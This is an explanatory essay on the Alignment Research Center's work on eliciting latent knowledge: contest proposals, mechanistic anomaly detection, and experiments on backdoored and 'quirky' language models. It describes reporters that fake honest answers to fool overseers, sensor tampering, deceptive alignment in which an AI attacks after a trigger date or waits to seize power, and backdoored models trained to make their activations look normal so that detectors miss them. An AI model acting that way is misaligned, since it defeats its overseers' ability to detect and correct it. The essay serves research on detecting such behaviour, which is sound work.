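Sam Marks received $20,000, the largest prize in the contest. ARC lists only his name under the idea of requiring the reporter to be *continuous*, meaning that small changes in the world should produce only small changes in the reporter's answers.

Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera. This takes one second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second and happens entirely between two camera frames. Almost nothing about the robbery has changed since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers. The human simulator's answer is "stolen" nine times and then suddenly switches to "safe", so a penalty on sudden changes in answers would catch it.

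It is hard to define when two situations are close. The natural measure is the distance between the predictor's internal states, but a small change in those can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, for example, inserting the word "not" is a small edit that reverses a fact. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly, and the human simulator's could easily change more smoothly. One could train the predictor to use a more continuous representation, but ARC doubted that one always exists. The world can also change abruptly. A tiny difference in how hard someone throws a ball may determine whether it clears a wall, and so where it is a few seconds later. The counterexample assumes something about how the predictor stores information, but nothing far-fetched. ARC had not found any definition of continuity that avoids the problem.

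Abram Demski's proposal also compares a situation with a slightly altered one, but uses the reporter to help make the alteration. A person picks a question and a different answer to it, in effect asking, "What if the alarm had been ringing?" The training process finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer, then recalculates everything that depends on the changed part. The reporter answers further questions, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

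With a direct translator, the change should affect the predictor's own representation of the alarm. Guards would come running, but whatever happened before the alarm would stay the same. With a human simulator, the smallest change may be to the picture or the sound, and the other answers would change to match what a viewer would guess. A viewer who hears an alarm infers that there is a robber, so the simulator would report one. The person who asked only for a ringing alarm can see that the robber should not be there.

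This works best if each answer depends on a fixed, small part of the predictor, which ARC had already argued is not possible in general. Otherwise, the reporter can fake its answers by monitoring one part of the predictor's computation. As long as that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If that part has been altered, the reporter uses the alteration to determine which "what if" question to answer, and simulates a human who has been told to imagine that scenario. Altering the monitored part is a much smaller change than altering the facts, so the training process will make that change instead, and the answers will pass every check. Such a reporter is elaborate, and ARC did not say how likely training was to find it, since the worst-case rules did not require an estimate.

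### Growing the reporter with the predictor

Three winning entries start with a predictor so simple that honest translation is the easiest way to answer questions. Training then produces a series of slightly more complex predictors and adjusts the reporter at each step, with a penalty on the size of the adjustment. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates.

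An example with invented numbers shows why this is plausible. Suppose that adding a human simulator takes 100 million bits, and that updating an honest reporter for the next predictor takes 5 million. Staying honest then takes fewer bits at every step. But after 40 steps the updates add up to 200 million bits, so the human simulator might have been favored if only the final reporter were judged.

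ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of representing the world, with no intermediate steps between it and the first. In the Game of Life, for instance, a predictor might track single cells and later also learn to reason about whole objects. The predictor can change smoothly by giving the new method a weight of 1% and gradually increasing it, but the honest reporter needs a whole new translation as soon as the new method appears. If that translation takes 200 million bits and a human simulator takes 100 million, training adds the human simulator. The resulting reporter is honest about what the predictor represents in the old way and simulates a human for the rest.

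One reply to this counterexample is that a good predictor might learn to translate between its two methods for its own purposes, and the reporter could reuse that translation. ARC answered that it was already assuming translation is more complex than either method, so it could easily also assume that the predictor would gain more by improving the new method than by learning to translate. That may be true, but the counterexample now depends on two assumptions about how knowledge grows during training: that new methods appear all at once, and that connecting them to old ones helps the predictor less than improving the new ones. Researchers could look for evidence about both in real networks.

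ARC rejected several other ideas more briefly. Training in realistic simulations, where the designers know the truth, would require a wide range of simulations that closely resemble the real world, and these are prohibitively difficult to build. If AI systems learned to generate them, the problem of eliciting knowledge would arise again for the simulator. Hiding random parts of the input makes the task harder for a human simulator, but the simulator can learn to make the best guess from what remains. Training many reporters and keeping those that agree helps only if some of them are already honest, and in ARC's test cases the dishonest ones would agree more easily.

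### Extrapolating to better evaluators

Other entrants proposed training on a series of better and better evaluators, hoping that the model would continue the series to the truth. Let *H*(*n*) be the *n*th evaluator, where a larger *n* means more careful judgement or more time for scientific inquiry, and suppose that *H*(*n*) is right about everything once *n* is large enough. People can provide labels from *H*(1) up to *H*(*N*), but they want the answers that an evaluator far beyond *N* would give.

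The Alignment Research Center objected that if the labels don't show which evaluator they came from, the model may learn to simulate some *H*(*M*) a little beyond *N* instead of learning direct translation. Training doesn't favour the honest reporter as long as this simulation is simpler and faster than direct translation, and *H*(*M*) may still miss some kinds of tampering.

Numbering the labels prevents this, because the model must now reproduce each evaluator's particular mistakes and so must learn how the answers depend on *n*. But ARC thought the simplest way to learn this is to model the process that produced the labels. Such a model can predict what people's labels look like when they are numbered 7. Nobody could have produced a real label numbered 10,000, so the model has no useful basis for predicting what follows that number and might treat it as a typing error.

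In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Alec Harris and three colleagues tried something close to the numbered version on two small language models, but described the evaluator in words instead of giving it a number. Each training prompt said who would judge the answer and what that judge's faults were. After training, the prompt described a better judge than any used in training. The researchers argue that accurately describing the faults in our feedback is easier than removing them.

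For their test on political writing, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,300 prompts with responses written from four points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, so that every example was biased. They gave one version of the model a correct description of the point of view, another no description, and a third randomly shuffled descriptions. They then told the model that its evaluator was unbiased, a description that had not appeared in its training, and gave it 1,350 new pairs of prompts that took opposite sides of an issue.

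The other test was about *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly, and the user was wrong half the time. Rejecting a wrong sum earned a reward of 1. Approving one earned *s*, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The prompt gave *s* as a "suggestibility level" of 33% to 100%. After training, the researchers set the level to 0%.

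| | Before training | No description | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed on political prompts | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Refusals on political prompts | 8.7% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong sums approved | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Sums judged correctly | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

Correct descriptions did better than shuffled ones on every measure, so the benefit did not come just from adding text to the prompt. On the political prompts, the method recovered a little under half of the even-handedness missing after training without descriptions. The researchers treat this result as directional, because the AI that graded the responses was closely related to the one that wrote the training examples. On the sums, the method worked in six of nine training runs and the model stayed sycophantic in the other three, a split that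 is not visible in the averages.

ARC's objection applies to this method, and the researchers raise nearly the same worry. A model may treat the description as pointing to the real evaluation procedures it knows about, and give little weight to a procedure that nobody runs. The researchers expect models to take such descriptions at face value to some extent, because a model that is unsure about its evaluator has reason to use any information in the prompt. But they remain uncertain and say this possible failure deserves more attention.

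The experiments give them some support, since both models moved in the right direction in response to descriptions that were not in their training. But the tasks were far easier than ELK. The Llama model could already write even-handedly before the training, and the right answers to one-digit sums were never in doubt. In the sums experiment, the training also rewarded the correct verdict much of the time. Rejecting a wrong sum earned more reward than approving it whenever *s* was below 1, which was half the range used in training. A suggestibility of 0% therefore required the model to go further in a direction it had already learned. Without a description, the two verdicts on a wrong sum earned the same reward on average, which may be why training without descriptions changed so little.

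In the vault, by contrast, no evaluator available during training can detect the expert theft. A model that has learned what increasingly careful people would say could still be simulating an evaluator who misses it. The results are therefore relevant to whether something short of a worst-case solution is enough, but they do not answer ARC's worst-case objection. Harris and his colleagues argue only that the method could be useful without solving alignment, for example by making early AI systems trustworthy enough to help find better methods.

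### Why the entries were so alike

ARC was surprised by how many good entries it received, and it found new perspectives, tricks and counterexamples among the submissions. It also concluded that most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated "how much convergence there would be amongst different proposals".

This may mean that few ideas were left to find. ARC could sort about 90% of the proposals into fewer than twenty strategies. By the Good-Turing estimate, a rule of thumb from statistics, the chance that the next find is of a new kind is roughly the share of finds so far that are the only one of their kind. Two families, continuity and causal interventions, each have a single entry in ARC's list of 29, so the chance that another winner would have brought a new family is about 2 in 29, or 7%. ARC also awarded no $50,000 prize, which supports this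 reading.

But the estimate applies only to more entries from the same source, and these entrants had much in common. They had all started from the same report, because the contest rules relied on links to it. The Alignment Research Center had also told them it would hold proposals that penalized only behaviour to a higher standard, and most of the winning families use the predictor's internal state.

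Entrants also read one another's ideas. David Dalrymple won $5,000 for a proposal he had made before the contest opened. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been about half as likely to think of the proposal if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the money.

ARC offered prizes for promising ideas it had already considered, because it wanted to support people while they learned the problem. Finding new ideas was not the contest's main purpose. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky told readers that the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. People who spend a few weeks learning a problem tend to rediscover what the people who posed it have already tried.

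The shared starting point seems to me the better explanation. The contest makes it less likely that a careful reader of the report could have found a simple fix, but it is weak evidence about strategies that take years of work or begin from a different picture of the problem. The approach to ELK that ARC turned to after the 2022 contest, detecting when a model's output has an abnormal cause, was not among the winning families. ARC didn't claim that the ideas had run out. It came closer to that conclusion after a later and much smaller contest on two mathematical problems about filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results* says ARC's main update was that the problems were hard and that it was probably not overlooking a simple solution.

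## The case for detecting abnormal reasons

By November 2022, ARC had moved almost entirely to the idea it had liked best at the end of its 2021 report, asking why a reporter's answers fit together. Christiano described the new version, developed with his colleague Mark Xu, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* means flagging an output when the internal mechanism behind it differs from the one that normally produces such outputs. In the vault example, the owner would find out why the diamond normally appears safe in the predictor's forecasts, then check whether it appears safe in each new forecast for the same reason.

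Christiano explained the change of direction in the comments on the post (paulfchristiano, 2022). ARC had started with penalties on things like length and running time because they didn't require it to solve philosophical problems or build complicated new machinery. It had since given up on easy solutions and was trying to define what it means for something to happen for the usual reason.

### What counts as the normal reason

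A forecast of a safe diamond is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to form a picture of a diamond, cameras at different angles have to agree, and the diamond has to stay in the same place between frames. Random pixels would practically never do this, so something about the predictor must explain the pattern.

ARC wants an explanation of why the predictor shows stable diamonds that refers only to the predictor's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the kind of inputs it receives. This rules out saying that training made the predictor match reality, where diamonds are stable. A simple predictor might keep a list of objects and predict that they stay where they are. A more complex one might track light bouncing off atoms, and show a stable diamond because the atoms hold their arrangement. ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove such an explanation for a complex predictor.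 It hopes for a *heuristic explanation*, which is weaker than a proof and open to revision, though it did not yet know how to define the term fully.

Suppose the explanation is that the cameras receive light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the atoms did not stay in place. It also fails if the robber tampers with the cameras, since they no longer receive light from the diamond. ARC argues that the explanation would fail even if the fake were an exact atomic replica. Atoms normally keep their arrangement because the forces between them resist small disturbances, whereas in the swap a huge disturbance happened to restore the same arrangement. If the diamond keeps appearing for the normal reason, ARC thinks we could plausibly define whatever the robber did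 as "not stealing the diamond".

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual measurements. In a July 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Xu gave the example of a factory that rejects any part whose measurements are too far from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks at how the model handles an input, so a strange input can pass if the model handles it in the usual way, and an ordinary-looking input can fail if the model handles it unusually.

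This approach avoids having to train a reporter on labels that both the direct translator and the human simulator would fit. The owner accepts a plan if the forecast shows a safe diamond and the reason is normal, which answers a single yes-or-no question. The owner needs some way to check whether the explanation applies, but doesn't need to understand it.

### The procedure step by step

The difficulty is that the diamond may appear safe for many reasons, some of them bad, and the owner may not be able to tell which are which. ARC proposed to work around this as follows:

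1. Collect a training set of cases in which the diamond appears safe and almost always is.
2. Find an explanation of why the predictor so often forecasts a safe-looking diamond on this set. The explanation should consist of parts that one can keep or leave out.
3. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of cases due to tampering or other bad reasons. The owner needs this upper limit but does not need to identify the bad reasons.
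4. Call a selection of parts, or *sub-explanation*, "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect on the training set. Since the bad reasons together account for less than ε, the set of all the good reasons must be one of these selections.
5. For a new case in which the diamond appears safe, find the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for as little of that appearance as possible. If it accounts for none or very little, treat the case as suspicious.

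In the simplest setting there are *N* separate reasons, only one of which operates at a time, and they have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*. A set of reasons *S* is plausibly good if

sum of *p*ₖ over the reasons in *S* ≥ (1 − ε) × (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)

The table below uses invented figures. It lists five reasons the diamond can appear safe and the share of such cases each accounts for. The last three columns show what happens when each reason applies in a new case.

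| Why the diamond appears safe | Share in training | ε = 0.3% | ε = 1% | ε = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the building | 60% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The vault door keeps the robber out | 30% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A guard stops the robber | 8% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The robber loses his nerve and leaves | 1.5% | Passes | Passes | Alarm |
| The camera repeats an old picture | 0.5% | Passes | Alarm | Alarm |

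If ε = 1%, a plausibly good set must cover at least 99% of the training cases. Suppose the door keeps a robber out in a new case. Every plausibly good set includes that reason, because leaving it out would reduce the coverage to 70%. Even the least favourable set therefore accounts for the whole appearance, and the case passes. Now suppose the camera repeats an old picture. The other four reasons cover 99.5% of the training cases, so they form a plausibly good set, but they account for none of the appearance in the new case. The test therefore raises an alarm, even though nobody has labelled the repeated picture as tampering.

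Real explanations will not divide so neatly. If the door accounted for 70% of a forecast and the repeated picture for 30%, the minimum would be 70%, and the owner would have to decide whether that was enough.

ARC also notes that the result depends on what one is allowed to leave out of an explanation. Leaving out a part should be like dropping a term from a sum. If sub-explanations could include or exclude arbitrary individual cases, one would nearly always cover the training set but not the new case, and the test would flag almost every new case.

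### When harmless reasons raise the alarm

The fourth row of the table shows what happens when ε is too large. The robber who loses his nerve has done no harm, but at ε = 3% a plausibly good set can leave him out. At ε = 0.3%, which is too small, no set can leave out the repeated picture, so the tampering passes. In this example ε has to lie between 0.5% and 1.5%.

In a more extreme case from ARC, ε is one in a billion, but a billion equally important mechanisms keep objects looking stable. Each accounts for only a billionth of the effect, so the test can't distinguish it from tampering. One solution is to make ε smaller, but ε has to stay above the rate of bad reasons, so this requires a cleaner training set. The other is to ask the AI for plans that rely on the various normal reasons about as often as the training cases do. ARC considered these false alarms mild and very manageable.

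False alarms become more serious when circumstances change. In the interview, Xu considered a model that has only seen dates before 2024. An explanation of its behaviour might rely on the year always being before 2024, so the first input from 2024 would look abnormal. One can't simply ignore such changes, because a dangerous AI might check for one before it acts. Filan gave the example of an AI that behaves well until day 50 and then attacks, and Xu supposed that its training covers only the first 40 days. The AI behaves well in training partly because its check for day 50 always comes out negative. When the check comes out positive, that explanation no longer applies, so the test can raise an alarm before anyone knows what the AI is about to do. ARC therefore hoped the approach would also help against *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI behaves well during training only because doing so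 serves some other goal.

Xu thinks it is practical to flag every new mechanism if new cases come from the same distribution as the training set. With a million clean examples, a mechanism that operates much more often than once in a million cases would probably have appeared already, so false alarms should occur in only about one in a million cases. People can inspect each flagged case and add harmless mechanisms to the list of normal ones.

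Filan objected that rare events sometimes call for an unusual response, and asked how an AI journalist should handle news like the brief armed revolt in Russia a few weeks earlier. Xu replied that an AI that reports the revolt in the way it reports everything else is still using its normal mechanism. Filan answered that, at a high enough level, learning a new board game may be the same kind of reasoning as learning the last one, but an AI that is always waiting for a chance to seize power is also doing the same thing throughout. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection". Nobody had a way of dividing up mechanisms that was coarse enough to allow ordinary flexibility but fine enough to catch a change of plan, which the method requires.

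### A good plan that has never happened before

Suppose the training set contains no attempted robberies. When a robber appears, the vault's AI stops him with a clever new defence. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason, so the test may flag the defence just as it would flag a faked picture. ARC considered this problem more severe than the false alarms caused by ε.

Vaniver, a reader of the post, thought this was the typical important case. If we ask an AI for a cancer cure, no earlier patient will have recovered in the same way. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, but can *be* healthy for a different one. Xu similarly wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but allows it to be there for any reason.

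ARC's proposed repair is to use two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and look for the common cause of their readings. If a diamond is present in half of the training cases, each sensor reports one about half the time. If the readings were independent, both sensors would report a diamond about a quarter of the time, but they both do so about half the time because the diamond causes both readings. The readings will still agree for this reason if someone protects the diamond in a completely new way, but they agree for a different reason if a robber tampers with each sensor separately.

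Xu illustrated this with five levers, each of which costs a dollar to move. Moving the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth and fifth each make one of the two sensors report a diamond whether or not there is one. An AI that looks for the cheapest way to get two good readings will spend two dollars on tampering rather than three on the wall. The original test would flag both plans because both are new.

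In the repaired test, the sub-explanation must still account for nearly all of the agreement between the sensors in training, but it must also account for each sensor's reading in the new case. Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, we look for the one that accounts for as little as possible of the fact that *both* readings are good.

- **The wall.** To account for each reading, the sub-explanation has to include the wall keeping the diamond safe. To account for the training set, it has to include a safe diamond making both sensors agree. Together these account for both readings being good, so the plan passes.
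- **The tampering.** The sub-explanation has to include the fourth lever affecting one sensor and the fifth affecting the other. But it can leave out the possibility of two false readings at once. If each sensor gave a false reading once in a thousand training cases, independently of the other, both would do so only once in a million, so this possibility hardly matters for explaining the training set. The sub-explanation therefore accounts for each reading but not for both, and the test flags the plan.

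Xu conceded that this sounds absurd, because if each reading is good then both are. The proposal depends on a kind of explanation that doesn't have to draw every logical consequence of its parts. Filan also suggested that the AI's wish to make the diamond appear safe could be a common cause of both false readings. Xu answered that an explanation has to describe how the particular action affects each sensor, because the AI's wish alone doesn't produce the readings. He admitted that he found this part confusing.

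Two sensors also don't seem enough to pick out the diamond itself, since a fake with the right look and weight would be a common cause of both readings too. ARC would presumably respond by using more relationships, because it says the real world offers a far richer set of them than one camera and one plate. It had mostly postponed the repair until it knew more about how explanations would work.

Even without the repair, ARC thought the approach was worth pursuing. An AI could still carry out plans that no human understands, as long as the last part of the story, in which the diamond shows up on camera, stays the same. For problems like deceptive alignment, it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and have people look at them more closely. But for ELK, ARC considers it "absolutely necessary" to handle situations unlike the training set.

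### Could the normal explanation also cover a theft?

Ramana Kumar, another reader, worried about the opposite error. An explanation of the predictor describes its internal circuits, which may not correspond to any human concept. Throughout the training set, some group of circuits might behave like a belief that objects persist without being one. On a new input, the same circuits could produce a picture of a safe diamond for the same internal reason, even though the diamond was gone.

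Christiano was willing to assume that the predictor's concepts are as strange as possible, but did not think this could happen. If the predictor correctly forecasts that a theft will leave the picture unchanged, some mechanism inside it has to compute how the theft produces that picture. The training set can be explained without that mechanism, so some plausibly good sub-explanation will leave it out. One such sub-explanation is enough to flag the theft as abnormal, even if other explanations cover both the normal cases and the theft. If the predictor is mistaken about what the camera will show, people can correct it with more data.

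He gave a similar answer when Vikrant Varma suggested that deceptive reasoning might itself be part of the normal explanation. An AI might decide on every input whether to tell the truth or betray its overseers, and always choose the truth in training. A sub-explanation that replaced this decision with a fixed "tell the truth" could account for the training set just as well, but it would fail on the first input where the AI decides to lie.

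Kumar then argued that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would have to be a case where the predictor knows the diamond is gone and the normal explanation still applies. But if knowing the diamond is gone automatically means the normal explanation doesn't apply, no such case is possible, and ARC has only redefined "knows".

Christiano disagreed. His underlying claim was roughly that if every small explanation of the model's behaviour in training also applies to the new input, the model doesn't know that anything odd is happening. Someone could refute this by finding two mechanisms that the model intuitively knows to be different but that no heuristic explanation separates. Or they could avoid the word "know" and describe how training might produce a model that carries out an elaborate plan to tamper with the sensors, even though no heuristic explanation distinguishes this from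 normal operation.

So the claim could be false. But we could not check a proposed counterexample without knowing what counts as a heuristic explanation, and Christiano accepted that the discussion would stay vague until ARC settled this. Like ARC's favourite ideas in 2021, the approach had no known counterexample partly because it was not yet specific enough for anyone to find one.

### Why ARC was optimistic

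ARC divided the remaining work into defining explanations, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them for real models. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about using them. Finding them, though, "seems quite difficult", and he thought there was a good chance that neither this plan nor any other would manage it. He still gave reasons for optimism about the overall approach:

- ARC had plausible ideas for finding explanations, which involved learning what features a model uses and then working backwards through it.
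- Where those ideas failed, it looked as if every approach to ELK might fail, because gradient descent couldn't learn the honest reporter even from correct labels. The difficulty would then not be specific to this approach, and ARC would have to deal with it anyway.
- If finding explanations were the only step that failed, ARC would have reduced ELK to a purely algorithmic problem, which he considered an exciting contribution.

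These arguments support different conclusions. Only the plausible ideas for finding explanations are evidence that the method will work. Other approaches may fail in the same places, which is a reason to prefer this method to its rivals but also makes any worst-case solution seem less likely. Reducing ELK to an algorithmic problem would be useful even if that problem had no solution.

Christiano distinguished two ways the plan could fail. If ARC could find explanations but couldn't use them to detect anomalies, it would probably stay interested in this direction, because the honest reporter still seemed closely connected to the reasons for regularities in the training data. If ARC couldn't find explanations at all, that might be "a more general challenge for ELK", though he didn't claim it would prove ELK impossible.

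One reader, Charlie Steiner, asked whether the method needed a second AI to inspect the first, and then perhaps a third to inspect the second. Christiano said it did not, because a computer could quickly check a proposed explanation, or a proposed sub-explanation that fails on the new input, so people would not have to trust whatever found it. An answer that is easy to check can still be hard to find, and Christiano thought that if the approach failed, the most likely reason was that ARC couldn't define explanations or couldn't find them. Xu was more pessimistic in his interview with Filan eight months later. He thought the most likely outcome was that "we just get nothing", but that if the approach worked at all, it would probably work for both familiar and unfamiliar situations.

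In November 2022, ARC believed that a worst-case strategy might exist and that it had the outline of one, but nobody could yet write that strategy down in full. ARC did not claim that training on behaviour alone would be enough, since its whole approach depends on what happens inside the model.

### Tests on language models

ARC recommended experiments on anomaly detection over direct experiments on ELK, because researchers could use the models of the time to study difficult anomaly detection problems but only easy versions of ELK. One suggestion was to train a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes it behave differently, and try to recognise inputs that set it off. Christiano considered this clean but artificial. A more natural test would be to tell whether a language model makes a character in a story scream because the character is scared or because the character is excited.

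EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tested detectors on "quirky" models, which it had trained to answer as accurately as they could when a question came with the name Alice, and to follow a fallible rule when it came with the name Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. EleutherAI gave the detectors only examples of Alice's answers to easy questions, and they then had to tell Bob's answers from Alice's on hard ones.

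The researchers scored the detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen Bob example a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen Alice example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. EleutherAI recalled in a later research update that a simple detector had averaged 0.95 in December 2023, and close to 0.99 where the models had become strongly quirky.

But a detector could do well on that test by noticing only whether the prompt contained "Alice". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each character. They trained their detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with the remaining twelve names for each character. Nearly all of the tasks were at least as hard after this change.

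The researchers trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many detectors. Most measured how far the model's *activations*, the internal values it computes while processing a prompt, were from those for trusted examples. Others estimated how much altering parts of the network would change the model's answer. The table gives scores for detectors that had seen only trusted examples. "Average" is the average score across these detectors, and "best" is the highest.

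| Task | Mistral average | Mistral best | Llama average | Llama best | Did Llama learn the quirk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 | No |
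| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 | No |

Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Detectors that could also use a batch of unlabelled test examples did better, but not reliably. The best of these averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

Some of the low scores are not failures of detection, because Llama never learned to treat Bob differently on the last three tasks and there was nothing abnormal to find. The science questions had another problem, since over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard one. Llama's published averages include these three tasks. For one of the better detectors using only trusted examples, leaving them out raises Llama's average from 0.76 to 0.84, about the same as Mistral's 0.85. The clearest failures are therefore on city populations and sentiment, where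 Llama had learned the quirk but the detectors did little or no better than chance on average. On populations, the same detector scored 0.99 for Mistral and 0.58 for Llama, so a detector that works on one model can fail on another of similar size.

The detectors also tended to succeed and fail together. Across tasks and network layers, the scores of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in exact proportion. Detection was generally easy where Alice's and Bob's activations formed clearly separate groups and hard where they did not. Trying many such detectors is therefore less informative than it sounds, because they mostly draw the same distinctions. Johnston and colleagues thought these methods might help where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and more realistic tests.

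A newer method gets better results, though on a different task. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ask how well trusted examples can explain a model's output. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how its error changes on each trusted example and on the new input, treating the model's own answer to the new input as correct. If the errors rise and fall together, the model probably relies on the same mechanism in both cases. Otherwise, the output is suspicious.

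On language models with backdoors, this method consistently scored an AUROC of at least 0.98. It worked even on models deliberately trained to make their activations look normal, a tactic that defeated activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to depend on aspects of the weights that hardly affect normal behaviour, because otherwise it would have harmed the model's ordinary performance and people would have noticed.

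That argument fits backdoors well, since an attacker adds them to a model that otherwise works normally. It applies less clearly to the vault. A predictor that models light and atoms might use the same weights to forecast a real diamond and a picture of one on a screen. It would then predict the tampering using its ordinary knowledge of physics, not a separate mechanism stored elsewhere in the weights.

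All these experiments are weak evidence about the worst case, whether the detectors succeed or fail. Good results on a few models with planted behaviours can't establish that a strategy works however training shapes the predictor. The researchers also wrote Bob's rules themselves, so the tests don't include a predictor that thinks in concepts people lack. The detectors' failures don't count against ARC's procedure, because none of the detectors carried it out. They measured how unusual the activations looked or how closely errors moved together, and did not search through explanations of the model's behaviour.

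Christiano believed that experiments could provide much stronger evidence once researchers could test ARC's method itself. If the method could detect backdoors, sensor tampering and natural differences between mechanisms, he saw no particular reason for it to stop working when models reached human ability. But testing it required heuristic explanations of real models, which ARC did not yet know how to define or find.

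## Heuristic explanations and whether they always exist

ARC's procedure for detecting anomalies needs an explanation of a model's behaviour that a computer can check. The obvious candidate is a formal proof, but in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) doubt that we can expect proofs "even for very simple properties of very small models". A proof has to exclude every way a claim could fail, however far-fetched. For example, to prove that balls bouncing around a very large frictionless pool table will spread out evenly, we would have to rule out that their collisions ever give rise to something like life, which might then keep the balls on one side.

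Running the model on many inputs is much easier, but we learn only what the model does. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, it probably does so nearly always. A copy that a cryptographer had scrambled beyond recognition would give the same outputs, so we can't learn much from them about how the circuit works. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network is doing in terms people understand, but that may not always be possible. ARC hopes that heuristic explanations, which later arguments can overturn, will be easier to get than proofs or accounts that people can follow.

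### Best guesses that arguments can revise

Mathematicians already reason like this informally. A random whole number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. Nobody can calculate the exact chance that *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime, but if we treat the two events as independent, we can multiply their probabilities and estimate it as 1/(ln *N*)². However, if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is odd too, which makes it more likely to be prime. All the known corrections of this kind together raise the estimate by about 30%.

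Other corrections are more drastic. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for *x* and *x* + 1, until we notice that one of them must be even, which leaves 2 and 3 as the only pair of primes.

The default in both cases is the *presumption of independence*. If we know the average values of *X* and *Y* but have no reason to think they are related, we guess that

E[*XY*] = E[*X*] × E[*Y*]

where E stands for the average. If someone then shows us how they are related, we can use the exact formula:

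E[*XY*] = E[*X*] × E[*Y*] + Cov(*X*, *Y*)

The covariance, Cov(*X*, *Y*), is positive if *X* and *Y* tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

Christiano and colleagues want what they call a *heuristic estimator*, a program that does this for any quantity. It takes a definition of the quantity *X* and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess, written Ẽ(*X*, π₁, …, πₙ). Unlike a proof checker, which can't verify a claim without a valid proof, a heuristic estimator returns a number even with no arguments and adjusts it as people add them.

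The researchers list six properties that a good estimator should have. Its estimate of a constant should be that constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates of the terms. It should take account of proofs, so that, given a proof that *X* is at least zero, it never gives *X* a negative estimate. Its estimates should not change when it is given irrelevant arguments, or when relevant ones are repeated or reordered. It should also presume by default that quantities are independent. The researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties.

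### Two circuits worked by hand

Let *u* and *v* be independent random numbers from the standard bell curve, with average 0 and variance 1. A small circuit calculates (*u* + *v*) × (1 + *v*), and we want the average output.

- **Default estimate.** The first factor averages 0 and the second averages 1, so the product is 0.
- **Corrected estimate.** Both factors contain *v*, so their covariance is the variance of *v*, which is 1. The estimate becomes 0 + 1 = 1.
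- **True value.** Multiplying out gives *u* + *uv* + *v* + *v*². The first three terms average 0 and the last averages 1, so the answer is 1.

One correction is enough here, but often several are needed. Christiano and colleagues describe a logic circuit with a default estimate of 30/64 and a true value of 2/8. The following circuit has the same two values. Its inputs *a*, *b* and *c* are fair coin flips, each 0 or 1.

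- Gate *D* is 1 if exactly one of *a* and *c* is 1.
- Gate *L* is 1 if *D* is 1 and at least one of *a* and *b* is 1.
- Gate *R* is 1 if *D* is 1 and at least one of *b* and *c* is 1.
- The output is 1 if exactly one of *L* and *R* is 1.

*L* and *R* are each 1 with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, so the output is 1 with probability 3/8 + 3/8, minus twice the probability that both are 1. The table shows how the estimate changes as we notice more about how *L* and *R* are related.

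| What we have noticed | Chance that *L* and *R* are both 1 | Chance that the output is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64 | 30/64 (47%) |
| *L* and *R* both depend on *D* | 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 18/64 | 12/64 (19%) |
| They also both depend on *b* | 1/2 × 5/8 = 20/64 | 8/64 (12.5%) |
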